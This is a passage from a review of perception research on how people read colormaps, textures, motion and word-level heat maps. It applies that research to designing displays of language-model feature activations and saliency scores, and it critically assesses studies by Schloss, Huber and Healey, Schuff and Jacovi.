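Sibrel and colleagues suggested that this small delay, a tenth of a second, might grow when people are distracted. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*. Participants read alien grids in ColorBrewer's blue on white, with a key. Half of them also watched a stream of phone messages and had to "like" any that mentioned a pet.

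With unlimited time, the 167 people in the analysis took about two seconds per correct answer and were 171 milliseconds faster when dark meant more than when light did. The layout of the key also affected this advantage, which was 273 milliseconds when "greater" was at the top of the key and 67 milliseconds when it was at the bottom. In the fitted model, a typical person distracted by messages made errors 2.6% of the time when dark meant more and 4.4% when light did. Without the messages, the rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, which is not a reliable difference.

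The disadvantage was much larger when another 117 people had only 1.75 seconds per picture. Under the fitted model, a typical person who answered in time was wrong about 15% of the time when dark meant more and 30% when light did. The messages did not reliably widen that gap, but they did affect how often people ran out of time. Distracted people ran out of time less often when dark meant more and "greater" was at the top than when either was reversed.

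The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence that distraction amplifies it, which consists of three statistical interactions with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. The untimed experiment may understate the bias because Kim and colleagues excluded 28 people who got fewer than 50 of 80 answers right. Someone who ignored the key and always chose the dark side would have scored 40, so this rule would have removed the most biased readers along with the careless ones.

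To explain why the key doesn't cancel the bias, Kim and colleagues fitted a race model of the decision, in which evidence for "left" and for "right" builds up at steady rates from varying starting points, and the first to reach a threshold becomes the answer. When light meant more, evidence for the correct side grew more slowly and evidence for the wrong side grew faster. In distracted people, the starting point for the dark side also varied more, so evidence for that side sometimes started close to the threshold, before they had worked out the key. Other models might fit as well, but this one accounts for the delays, errors and missed trials together.

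Schloss is an author of all five studies, and most participants were students or online workers. Neuroscientists often use scales on which light means more, and Sibrel and colleagues suggest that these experts may have learned the opposite expectation. Interpretability researchers who regularly look at viridis might have too.

### One highlight on two pages

Suppose a tool highlights the Golden Gate sentence in translucent red, with opacity equal to the activation divided by its maximum. The mixing formula gives *Gate* the RGB colour (1, 0.6, 0.6) on a white page and (0.4, 0, 0) on a black one. *Bridge* is pure red on both.

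| | Other words | *Gate* | *Bridge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity of the highlight | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| L* on the white page | 100 | 74 | 53 |
| L* on the black page | 0 | 19 | 53 |

The patch behind *Bridge* is physically identical in the two versions, but it is the darkest background on the white page and the lightest on the black one. On white, the dark-is-more and opaque-is-more biases both make *Bridge* look strongest. On black, the opaque-is-more bias still favours *Bridge*, but the dark-is-more bias would make *Gate* look stronger than *Bridge* and the words without a highlight look strongest of all. A hotspot bias would favour *Bridge* on both pages, if a single bright word counts as a hotspot.

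The lightness values are calculated, and the biases were measured with grids and smooth maps. The claim that readers will take *Bridge* as the strongest word on the black page is an inference, based mainly on the second experiment of 2019. In that experiment, people were faster when lighter colours meant more on a scale that faded into a dark background, as this highlight does on the black page. The greys in the first experiment also faded into black, but the difference there was not reliable, and none of these experiments used highlighted words or a red that fades into black. The conflict might also slow readers down on the black page even if they reach the right answer.

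*Gate* may also look weaker on a black page than on a white one. Its lightness is 56% of the way from the page's to *Bridge*'s on white but only 36% on black, so a reader who judges by lightness would rate the same activation lower there. The key's background has to change with the page too, because a key with a white backing on a black page would show 0.4 as a pale pink that matches nothing in the text.

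A tool could instead keep the opaque white-to-red colours when the page turns black. The inactive words would then sit in white boxes, and the scale would no longer fade into the page. The evidence for this design is mixed. People who saw ColorBrewer's reds on black without a key still took dark to mean more, which favours *Bridge*, but with the blue–white scale on black, response times showed no advantage for dark meaning more. The white boxes would also contrast most with the page, so they would probably draw attention to the inactive words.

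## Experiments on texture and motion

Texture or motion can add a second number or a direction to a display that already shows one number with a colormap. Much of the research on both comes from people who visualize the flow of air or water. Their data are vector fields, much like the movement of tokens from layer to layer.

### What people notice in a texture

A texture in this sense is a field of small repeated marks, such as dots or dashes. Their size, density, orientation, contrast with the background and regularity of spacing can each represent a value. Ware and Knight (1995), in *Using Visual Texture for Information Display*, proposed building textures from Gabor patches, small striped patches that fade out at the edges. The brightness of a patch relative to the background is

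g(x, y) = C · exp(−(x² + y²)/2w²) · sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)),

where C is the contrast, θ sets the orientation of the stripes, and w and f set the width of the patch and the spacing of the stripes. If w and f change together, they control the size of the texture. One patch can then show three numbers, through its contrast, orientation and size.

Each cell in the primary visual cortex responds to a small part of the view, and most strongly to lines or edges of one orientation and size. Ware (2010), in *Towards a Perceptual Theory of Flow Visualization*, describes the area as a set of filters that process every part of the view for every orientation and size at once. Differences in a texture's orientation and size should therefore be quick to see. But texture can show less spatial detail than colour, because a patch of texture needs room for at least a stripe or two, while a colour needs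 only a pixel.

Healey and Enns (1999), in *Large Datasets at a Glance*, tested height, density and regularity. Participants briefly saw a field of small upright strips and said whether it contained a group that differed from the rest. They found taller strips easily and had more trouble with shorter, denser or sparser ones. Differences in regularity were very hard to see. Random variation in the strips' colours made texture differences harder to find, but variation in texture hardly affected the search for a colour. Huber and Healey, in *Visualizing Data with Motion*, state the general rule that people see colour patterns before texture patterns. Readers could therefore easily overlook hatching added to the coloured backgrounds of a text heat map to show a second score.

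According to an earlier experiment that Huber and Healey cite, people need a difference of at least 15 degrees to distinguish static marks by their tilt. A dash looks the same after half a turn, so it has at most 12 distinct tilts, and those for the highest and lowest values are next to each other. A designer who wants the two ends of a scale to look different could limit it to a quarter turn, which leaves seven tilts. These experiments tested whether people notice a difference, but not how accurately they can read a number from a texture.

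### Direction and strength

In a vector field, orientation can show the line along which each vector points. Ware calls this the vector's orientation and distinguishes it from the sign (which way the vector points along that line) and the magnitude (its strength). Many displays show only some of the three.

The most common display is a grid of arrows. Streamlines instead follow the flow from chosen starting points and draw the resulting curves. Line integral convolution (LIC) covers the whole picture with a texture:

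1. Fill the picture with random grey noise.
2. From each pixel, trace the flow a short way forwards and backwards.
3. Average the noise along this path, and give the pixel the result.

Neighbouring pixels on the same path average almost the same noise, so they get similar greys, while pixels on different paths don't. The noise therefore looks smeared along the flow. Reversing the flow leaves the average unchanged, so the texture doesn't show the sign. If all the paths have the same length, the texture doesn't show the strength either.

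| Display | Sign | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow grid | Arrowheads | Arrow length or colour | Each arrow takes up many pixels |
| Streamlines | Needs arrowheads or fading strokes | Needs colour or line width | Can miss features between the lines |
| LIC | Missing | Needs colour | Sign is ambiguous |

When arrows show direction by their angle and strength by their length, the weakest are too short for readers to see where they point, and the strongest overlap their neighbours. Both problems get worse when some vectors are hundreds of times stronger than others, as they can be in a neural network.

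A single colormap doesn't suit both strength and direction, because strength increases from zero while direction returns to its starting point after a full turn. On a ramp from white to red, directions of 1 and 359 degrees would get opposite colours although they are almost the same. Designers therefore usually draw lines or arrows of equal length for direction and use colour for strength.

In *Stevens Dot Patterns for 2D Flow Visualization*, Tateosian, Dennis and Healey tried to show orientation with much less ink. They used a model by the vision scientist Kent Stevens, in which people join each dot to its neighbours with imaginary lines and see the most frequent orientation among them. Their program moves dots until the orientation the model predicts matches the flow. The dots leave most of the background free for a colormap, which would suit a display that needs both a direction and a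 score. However, they didn't test the patterns on users, and dots alone don't show which way the flow runs along the orientation.

### Following a path

Laidlaw and colleagues (2001) ran the best-known user study of flow displays. They compared two arrangements of short arrows, two of flow lines, a set of wedges and line integral convolution (LIC). Participants located the critical points, where the flow is zero, and classified them. They also predicted where a particle released at the centre of a circle would cross its edge. No display was best at every task, but people generally did better when a display showed the sign of the vectors and drew the lines of flow.

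Ware's explanation for the particle task is that following a particle means tracing a line by eye, and that cells in the visual cortex that respond to neighbouring pieces of one line seem to excite each other and suppress the cells beside the line. A continuous line should therefore be easiest to trace, followed by short dashes placed end to end, then scattered dashes, then pairs of dots. One of Laidlaw's comparisons supports part of this order, because people made smaller errors when arrows lined up head to tail than when they were placed randomly. The two displays also had different styles of arrow, though, so alignment may not fully explain the difference.

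A line can show the sign only if its two ends differ. An arrowhead makes them differ, and so does a stroke that fades from dark to light. Ware thinks the fading stroke may give the stronger cue, because one end has no clear edge, but probably breaks up the longer line that people need for tracing. As of 2010, nobody had measured which design best balances showing the sign with keeping the line easy to trace.

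### Speed on a drawn path

Strength can also vary along a single line, as a traveller's speed does along a route on a map. *Assessing the Graphical Perception of Time and Speed on 2D+Time Trajectories* (Perin, Wun and colleagues, 2017) compares static ways of showing such speeds. The 18 participants saw straight and curved paths and clicked on the fastest or slowest point. The path showed speed by its colour value (pale for slow, dark for fast), by its width, or by tick marks at equal intervals of time, which are further apart where speed is higher. Some versions combined two of these or showed only the time. The error was the difference between the speed at the chosen point and the correct speed, divided by the range of speeds on the path.

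Colour value tended to produce smaller errors than width. The difference was small on straight paths and clear on curved ones, where bends distort the apparent width. On curved paths, tick marks alone did about as well as colour. Tick marks were also the best way to show time in a task where participants clicked the point at which a quarter, half or three quarters of the journey time had passed. Perin and colleagues recommend colour value for speed and tick marks for time.

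Colour may have beaten width here, even though luminance was among the worst channels in the experiments on single marks, because participants had to find an extreme rather than estimate a number. The colour scale also had an advantage, since Perin and colleagues gave more of its range to the most common speeds and describe no similar adjustment for width. They discarded 138 trials with errors above half the range, reasoning that people had probably looked for the wrong extreme. These decisions are reasonable, but they make it harder to conclude that colour works better than width in general.

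A tool can use a model's layers as tick marks on a token's path by drawing a dot for each layer. A wide gap between two dots means that the layer changed the token's position a lot. Perin's results suggest that the dots may be enough to show where the largest change happened, but the paths in those experiments had no loops or sharp corners, and a token's path may have many.

### Noticing that something moves differently

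Huber and Healey tested how well people can detect differences in flicker, direction and speed. Eight to ten members of a computer science department took part in each experiment. They saw a 20 by 20 grid of yellow squares on black and reported whether a 3 by 3 group differed from the rest.

In the flicker trials, the on–off cycles of the two groups differed in length by 120, 240, 360 or 480 milliseconds. When all the squares with the same cycle turned on and off together, people were wrong in 0.9% of trials. When the squares started their cycles at different moments, the error rate rose to 46.5%, which is close to guessing. A tool that shows feature activations as flicker would therefore have to make equal values flicker in step across the whole page.

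Huber and Healey recommend cycles of at least 120 milliseconds in their abstract, but a difference of at least 120 milliseconds between cycles in their conclusion. Both figures are the smallest values tested, and accuracy was already excellent at them, so they are safe settings but don't show where detection begins to fail. Older work they cite found that people can distinguish flicker rates only 2 to 5% apart when they look straight at the light, but may need a difference of 100% or more at the edge of vision.

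For direction, they varied the difference between the groups from 10 to 90 degrees. Errors were high at 10 degrees and much lower from 20 degrees on. But people were still slow at 20 degrees, so a display meant to be read at a glance needs a larger difference than the recommended 20.

The speed threshold is a difference of 0.43 degrees of visual angle per second, converted from a measurement of 16 pixels per second. The abstract omits "per second", which makes the figure easy to misquote. At that difference, people made errors in 0.4% of trials and took 801 milliseconds. At half that difference, they made errors in 10% of trials and took 1,087 milliseconds. All the squares moved slowly, at 0.27 to 0.92 degrees per second. By Weber's law, a faster display would probably need larger differences.

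Huber and Healey then applied the results to simulated supernovas, sorting the speeds into six categories from 0 to 42 pixels per second. They write that neighbouring categories are noticeably different, but most are 8 pixels per second apart, a difference their participants often missed. At the safe spacing of 16, the same range holds only three moving speeds (10, 26 and 42) and a still one. The white-to-red ramp has about nine noticeable steps even on a small dot, according to Szafir's thresholds.

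Motion is better at attracting attention. In experiments by Bartram and colleagues, which Huber and Healey summarise, people did a demanding task while symbols elsewhere on the screen occasionally changed. They noticed a symbol that began to move more easily than one that changed colour or shape, both near the centre of their view and at its edge. Motion could suit SAE features when used this way, because most tokens would stay still.

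### Reading a number from motion

In *Evaluating Graphical Perception of Visual Motion for Quantitative Data Encoding*, Esmaeili, Kabir and colleagues tested how accurately people judge the size of a difference in speed, not just whether they notice it. In their first experiment, 92 students saw two circles and set a slider to show how many times faster the second one was. The circles moved up and down, expanded and shrank, or flickered, at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. The true ratios ranged from 1.125 to 15. Errors were smallest for vertical motion and largest for flicker.

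People were also faster and more accurate when the circles moved independently than when they were synchronised. Esmaeili and colleagues contrast this with Huber and Healey's flicker result and suggest that synchronisation helps people detect categories but not estimate amounts. The two results are compatible, though, because the experiments used synchronisation differently. Huber and Healey's squares with equal cycles turned on and off together. In this experiment, the circles moved at different speeds, and the faster one had to stop and wait for the slower one, which left less time to compare them.

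The second experiment added vibration and compared four kinds of motion with five static encodings. Its 41 participants took part online while an experimenter watched their screens. The true ratios ran from 1.5 to 4 and averaged 2.75. In the table, rank 1 is the most accurate or the fastest, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant bias.

| Encoding | Accuracy rank | Response time rank | Average answer minus true ratio |
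|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 3 | −0.09 |
| Length | 1 | 2 | −0.10* |
| Expansion | 2 | 4 | −0.28* |
| Angle | 3 | 2 | −0.57* |
| Flicker | 3 | 3 | −0.23* |
| Vertical motion | 3 | 4 | +0.14 |
| Area | 4 | 3 | +0.03 |
| Colour | 4 | 1 | −0.74* |
| Vibration | 5 | 2 | −0.26 |

The last column shows only whether people tended to overestimate or underestimate. With area, for example, overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, but individual answers were among the less accurate. Stevens's exponent of 0.7 and Lee and colleagues' exponent of 0.424 both predict that people will underestimate ratios of areas, but these participants did not.

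Three of the four kinds of motion ranked above colour, but this is only weak evidence that people would read an activation better from a pulsing word than from a coloured one. For colour, participants judged how many times darker one circle was than the other. Speed has a natural zero, so "three times as fast" has a clear meaning, but a ratio of darkness depends on the starting point the designer has chosen. The result shows that people are bad at judging such ratios, which readers of a heat map with a key don't need to do.

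The order among the kinds of motion is also uncertain. Vertical motion beat expansion in the first experiment but ranked below it in the second, where the difference was not significant. Vibration was the only clearly poor choice, significantly less accurate than every other encoding. Some participants reported eye strain from both vibration and flicker.

Both experiments showed only two moving objects at a time. In a paragraph of pulsing words, a reader would have to find the two words they want to compare and ignore the rest.

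### How fast a speed looks

If people systematically misjudge speed, a tool could in principle correct for it, as a perceptually uniform colormap does for colour differences. Birkeland, Turkay and Viola (2014), in *Perceptually Uniform Motion Space*, tried to do this for moving dots. Participants saw two fields of dots, one above the other, and said how many times faster the upper one moved. The first round had 22 participants, and the true speed ratios ranged from 1 to 6.

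People underestimated the ratio between dot speeds more as the ratio grew. Their answers were almost correct on average for ratios below 2 and about 20% too low for ratios above 5.5. Fitting Stevens's power law gave an exponent of 0.84, so dots moving twice as fast seem about 1.8 times as fast, and dots moving six times as fast seem about 4.5 times as fast.

People underestimated the ratio when the slower dots moved at less than about 1.7 degrees per second, and overestimated it at higher speeds. A power law can't account for this, since it predicts the same perceived ratio at any overall speed. Birkeland and colleagues found that their own curves fitted the data better. The direction of the dots had no consistent effect. Neither did changing from lightness contrast to purely chromatic contrast, although earlier studies had found that motion looks slower when only the hue differs from the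 background.

They used these trends to calculate a factor by which to multiply the speed of the upper dots. Following their description, it is

F = 1 / (C_σ · C_s · 0.74), where
C_σ = 1 + 0.485 ln σ and
C_s = 1 − 0.0104 s² + 0.0268 s − 0.0164.

Here s is the true ratio, and σ is the speed of the slower dots divided by 0.83 degrees per second. (The final printed formula has a leftover term for direction in place of C_s, and it adds a constant that the description implies should be subtracted.) If the slower dots move at 0.83 degrees per second and the faster dots move six times as fast, F is about 1.8, so the tool speeds up the faster dots. If the slower dots move at 5.8 degrees per second and the faster dots move twice as fast, F is 0.7.

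The constant 0.74 comes from a second round of testing, in which the first version of the correction made people underestimate ratios by 26% on average. In the third round, with ten new participants, the final version produced errors that no longer depended much on the ratio or the overall speed. But the average error was larger with the correction (−17.8%) than without it (−11.5%). Taken literally, the constant would also make one of two sets of slow dots that should move equally fast move a third faster than the other.

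The correction needs a reference speed, and a field with hundreds of different speeds has no obvious one. It also changes where the dots go, since a dot that moves faster than its speed in the data will arrive at the wrong place. Birkeland and colleagues therefore advise tracing dots only for a short time and using static flow lines for longer paths. They conclude that moving particles are better for an overview than for accurate values.

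If a tool made the words in the Golden Gate sentence pulse, *Bridge* might pulse 2.5 times as fast as *Gate*. The exponent of 0.84 was measured on drifting dots and may not apply to pulsing words. If it does, *Bridge* would seem 2.2 times as fast, which is a smaller distortion than for circles whose area is proportional to the activation.

### Animating a flow that doesn't change

In a steady flow, the direction and strength at each place stay the same. Animation can still show which way the flow runs, because the marks move in that direction. Ware, Bolan and colleagues (2016) compared two animated displays with static arrow grids and static, evenly spaced streamlines in *Animated Versus Static Views of Steady Flow Patterns*. In one animation, short streaks moved along their own length, and in the other, short lines drifted at right angles to their length.

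When people searched for an unusual pattern among many similar ones, they were faster and more accurate with both animations than with either static display. When they had to trace a particle's path from the centre of a circle to its edge, they did best with the moving streaks, but the lines that drifted sideways gave worse results than either static display.

The sideways lines separate the effects of motion and shape because they moved in the correct direction but were oriented across it. Movement was enough for finding an odd pattern, but tracing a path seems to need marks that lie along it, as Ware's account of line tracing would predict. His preference for continuous lines fits these results less well, since the short streaks did better than unbroken streamlines. The streaks probably benefited from showing the sign.

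This is the best evidence for using motion in interpretability tools. If a researcher wants to see how hundreds of tokens move between two layers, animated streaks may be faster than a grid of arrows at revealing a group that moves in a different direction. However, the evidence comes from smooth flows, where neighbouring points move alike, and neighbouring points in projected activations may not.

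### Speed as a second cue

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Motion-Based Visual Encoding Can Improve Performance on Perceptual Tasks*, tested speed in animated line charts, where it repeated information the lines already showed. Participants saw four lines appear and named the one with the highest average, the most variation or the most significant spike. Depending on the version, lines moved faster if they had a higher average, more variation or a bigger spike.

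Speed helped a little when it showed the quantity people were judging. It raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.10 for averages and 1.12 for variation, compared with an earlier experiment in which all lines moved at the same speed. When speed showed variation but people were judging averages, the odds fell by a factor of 1.25. Speed hurt judgements of spikes in every version, even when the line with the biggest spike moved fastest. This may be because a spike on a fast line is visible for less time, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

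Explaining what speed meant also seemed to help, particularly for variation. But participants always did the trials without an explanation before the trials with one, so part of the improvement could come from practice.

The gains from matching the animation to the reader's question are small, and a tool's designer rarely knows that question in advance. A training curve that is drawn faster because its average is higher could mislead a reader looking for instability. The comparison with static charts also gives little reason to animate. With four lines, the static chart was the best or joint best display for variation and spikes. An animation did better only for averages, and in that animation all the lines grew together and stayed on the screen. Participants also ranked the static chart as their favourite.

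### What motion costs

Motion takes time to read. In Esmaeili's second experiment, with only two objects to watch, people answered fastest with colour and slowest with expansion and vertical motion. The slowest pulses, at 0.2 cycles per second, take five seconds to complete one cycle. Hu's participants preferred animations of about 5 seconds but were most accurate at about 6.5 seconds, so people who set the speed themselves may choose one that is too fast for them.

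The range of usable speeds is narrow too. Esmaeili and colleagues kept to 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, a 15-fold range, because slower changes are hard to detect and faster ones are hard to distinguish. If *Bridge*, with an activation of 10, pulses three times a second, a token with an activation of 0.5 takes almost seven seconds to pulse once and will probably look as if it were off. A tool would therefore have to clip or compress raw activations before turning them into speeds, as it does for colours.

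Motion attracts attention, which becomes a drawback once the reader has seen the signal and wants to read the text around it. Bartram and colleagues asked people how distracting each kind of movement was. People rated flicker the least distracting, then oscillation, then expansion-like movement, and travel over long distances the most. But flicker was also the least accurate of the three kinds of movement in Esmaeili's first experiment, so the least distracting kind may be a poor choice for showing amounts. Properties of motion can also interfere with each other. When Huber and Healey showed weather data through flicker, direction and speed together, some flicker rates made direction and speed harder to see.

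Some readers can't view moving displays safely or comfortably. Fast flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines advise against more than three flashes per second, with exceptions for small or faint ones. Huber and Healey's recommended minimum cycle of 120 milliseconds means more than eight flashes per second, while the fastest rate Esmaeili and colleagues used was three. Many people find movement on a screen unpleasant for other reasons, and operating systems let them request less of it. A tool that respects this setting needs a static version of every moving display.

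Researchers need still images for their papers. A printed frame of a flickering word shows it as either on or off, but not how fast it flickers. Streaks lose less information in print because their length can still show speed. Birkeland and colleagues added tails to half of their moving dots, with lengths proportional to speed, and the average error fell from 0.34 to 0.30. The tails helped most at high speeds.

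## Experiments with heat maps over text

Text heat maps colour words. Unlike the circles, grids and terrain in the earlier experiments, words differ in length and have meanings, and readers have their own opinions about which ones matter. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the most common kind of highlight explanation gives every token its own score, so it matters whether people can read these scores correctly. Two studies, by largely the same researchers, have tested whether they can.

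### Rating words with random scores

For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw the same 150 short sentences from online reviews, in random order, presented as explanations of a model that classifies sentiment. For one word in each sentence, they answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?" This produced 7,500 ratings.

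Each word had a background colour between white, for a score of 0, and pure red, for a score of 1, the same colours as the white-to-red ramp analysed earlier. All letters had the same width, so the coloured area of a word was proportional to its number of characters.

The researchers drew the scores at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a model, because real scores would have mixed up two explanations. If a real model gave *wonderful* a high score and a participant rated it as very important, the participant might have read the colour correctly, or might have ignored it and relied on the meaning of the word. With random scores, *wonderful* is pale as often as it is dark. If people still rate long words above short ones, or emotional words above neutral ones, the scores can't be the reason.

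Random scores also cover the whole colour range evenly for every kind of word. But many of the maps look absurd, with a bright red full stop beside a white *wonderful*, and this may lead people to rely on their own judgement more than they would with a sensible map.

The experiment tests whether people give the same rating to words with the same score. It can't show that people overestimate a word, because no rating is the correct one for a score of, say, 0.5.

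### Separating the influences

Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with a generalised additive mixed model (GAMM). It assumes that each participant forms an impression of importance on a continuous scale, and that six thresholds divide this scale into the seven possible ratings. In simplified form,

impression = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + a + b · score.

The fitting procedure estimates each f from the data as a curve that can rise, level off or fall. If a factor makes no difference, the procedure flattens its curve to a horizontal line. The last two terms vary from person to person. In them, a accounts for people who give high ratings to everything, and b accounts for people who respond more strongly to colour than others do. The full model has similar terms for individual sentences, and terms for pairs of factors, such as word length and score.

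In effect, the fit shows whether the same person rates a long word higher than a short one when both have the same score and appear in sentences of the same length. Participants differed significantly in both a and b, much as participants in Stevens's experiments differ in their exponents.

### What shifted the ratings

The score influenced ratings by far the most. Ratings rose with the score along the whole scale, except close to 1. This may be because the colour ramp's lightness changes least there, but the study didn't test other colours.

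Among words with the same score, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise would make sense if people respond to the amount of red as well as its strength. Schuff and colleagues have no complete explanation for the fall.

Ratings were lower in longer sentences. A longer sentence contains more shades of red, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that people avoid the top ratings when they have no example of the strongest possible colour. Ratings also rose during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence. People may have rated cautiously at first to leave room for stronger colours later.

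People rated a word lower when other words in its sentence had higher scores, even though its colour was the same. One participant counted four levels of red in a sentence, judged the rated word's to be the third darkest, and so gave it a 3.

Finally, words with strongly positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones. People seem to have partly rated how much a word would matter to them, which is easier to judge than how much it mattered to the model. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why a full stop would be important.

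In their comments, people also treated a very light colour and an apparent lack of colour as different categories, though the scores behind them hardly differ. With SAE features, there is a real difference between a weak activation and zero, but its pale red may look like no colour.

### Which effects recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated 150 German sentences as explanations of a fact-checking model. Their third study used scores from a real attribution method, integrated gradients. This method adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along a path from a reference input to the actual input. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews, a third of them on the plain heat map and the rest on two alternative displays.

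A year later, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. Of the 100 people in the analysis, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the words according to each word's average contribution. The table shows which factors significantly affected ratings of the plain heat map in each of the five experiments.

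| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word's sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |
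| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Word length is the only distorting factor that had an effect in every experiment, across two languages, two tasks and three sources of scores. The drift over the session appeared in all but one experiment, where each person saw only 50 sentences with the plain heat map and so had less time to drift.

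The design of the experiments may explain why an effect of rank appeared in some and not in others. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a word with a score of 0.7 in a long sentence will almost always be about 30% of the way down the ranking. Score and rank then carry nearly the same information, so a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. In short sentences, the rank of a given score varies more by chance, and real attribution scores are not evenly spread. The rank effect appeared with the short random-score sentences and with both kinds of real score. It did not appear in the two experiments that combined random scores with longer sentences, so those two results are weak evidence against it.

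The other effects are less certain. Word frequency and position in the sentence each had an effect in only one of five experiments, which could be chance. Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effect of capitalisation with both kinds of score, but their statistics show no significant effect for SHAP (p = 0.71). The effect of grammatical role may depend on the task, because it appeared in all three fact-checking experiments and in neither of the sentiment ones. In the German study, ratings were highest for numbers and for time expressions such as "today", which are both useful for checking a fact.

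In the German study, a word entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units higher on the continuous scale than one in lower case, and a word with a capital first letter scored 0.4 units higher. The thresholds between ratings are about 1.7 units apart on average, so full capitals add roughly one point on the seven-point scale and a capital first letter adds roughly a quarter of a point. The estimate for full capitals is very imprecise, with a standard error of about half its size.

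### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly tested whether the colour of one word affects the rating of the next. Their example is *York* in "New York". If a map gives *New* and *York* separate scores, a reader may not keep the scores separate.

The researchers added the colours of the left and right neighbours to the statistical model, and treated neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word separately from those that didn't. Two words, such as "ice hockey" or "more than", counted as a phrase if they belonged together in the sentence's grammatical structure and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. The results changed little when they varied the cutoff for "unusually often" or the way they measured it.

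A neighbouring word with a higher score can make a word seem more important, which is called assimilation, or less important, which is called contrast.

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation, for words with medium scores (p = 0.04) | No effect |
| Left, no phrase | Contrast (p = 0.002) | No effect |
| Right, same phrase | No effect | Assimilation for low scores, contrast for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
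| Right, no phrase | Contrast (p = 0.049) | No significant effect (p = 0.06) |

Jacovi and colleagues say that the SHAP experiment confirmed their general findings that left and right neighbours have different effects, that phrases matter, and that the neighbours' influence depends on the word's own score. This is true, but every specific effect that was significant in one experiment is missing in the other. They suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores don't. The SHAP experiment also had little more than half as many participants, which makes small effects harder to detect.

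Several of these p-values are close to 0.05, and with eight tests one would expect an occasional false positive. Only the contrast with an unrelated left neighbour would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The study is good evidence that neighbours can influence ratings, but it is too early to predict how.

A designer could do little with these results, as the Golden Gate example shows. *Golden*, *Gate* and *Bridge* form one phrase and have activations of 0, 0.4 and 1. According to the random-score experiment, *Golden* should lower the rating of *Gate* and *Bridge* should have no effect. According to the SHAP experiment, *Golden* should have no effect, and *Bridge* should raise or lower the rating depending on whether 0.4 counts as a low or a medium score.

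### Contrast between colours or between meanings

Simultaneous contrast may explain some of these effects, since it should make people rate a medium red lower when it sits between two dark ones. In the random-score experiment, unrelated neighbours on both sides produced a contrast effect, which fits this explanation well.

However, simultaneous contrast depends only on the colours and their layout, so it should be the same for "New York" as for two unrelated words in the same reds. It can't turn into assimilation because the words form a phrase. It also doesn't explain why left and right neighbours would differ, while reading order does. If the phrase effects are real, language must therefore play a part. Jacovi and colleagues borrow an explanation from social psychology, where people who attend to a whole tend to assimilate its parts and people who attend to details tend to contrast them.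 A phrase may encourage readers to attend to the whole.

Assimilation may not be a mistake. If *New* is dark red and *York* is pale, a reader could sensibly conclude that the model reacted to the city and that *York* was part of the reason. The question was about importance to the model, not the shade of red, so a reader could see both colours accurately and still rate *York* highly.

Colour can't fully explain the rank effect either. One of the alternative displays in the integrated-gradients study used bars instead of colours, and rank still affected ratings, even though colour contrast can't act on a bar's height. People apparently rate each word by comparing it with the others in the sentence, whatever the display looks like. Much of the rank effect therefore seems to arise when people turn what they see into a number, rather than when they see it.

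Simultaneous contrast and language are both plausible explanations for the neighbour effects, but neither study separated them, so how much each contributes is unknown. An experiment could separate them by asking people to match a word's colour to a key instead of rating its importance, or by using strings of meaningless letters.

Jacovi and colleagues go further and question whether explanations of text should use single words at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes one alternative, which scores pairs of longer spans from different parts of the input. A span such as "New York" would then have one score and one colour, instead of two that the reader has to combine.

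### Bars instead of colours

Schuff and colleagues showed each participant in the integrated-gradients study 50 sentences with the plain heat map, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours. Each bar stood in an area separate from the text, and the bottom and top of this area marked 0 and 1. These limits should help, because *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) notes that bars support accurate estimates but are hard to interpret without reference points. All bars were the same width, regardless of word length.

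With bars, the effect of word length disappeared and the fitted curve was almost perfectly flat, but the same people still showed the effect when they rated heat maps (p < 0.0001). The cause is probably the larger coloured area of long words, because people who simply believed that long words matter more should have shown the effect with bars too.

Switching from colour to another property of the word, such as font size, might not help. Alexander, Chang and colleagues found in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* that irrelevant features of a word, including its number of letters, can bias people's judgements of its font size. Tool builders have known about the length problem for some time. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a program that highlights words in shades of yellow, and states that the program doesn't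 correct for word length.

Bars did not remove the rank effect, which surprised Schuff and colleagues. They had expected people to judge each word against the bar's marked limits instead of against the other words. Word frequency still affected ratings, and so did a word's position in the sentence (p = 0.02), which had not affected them with colour.

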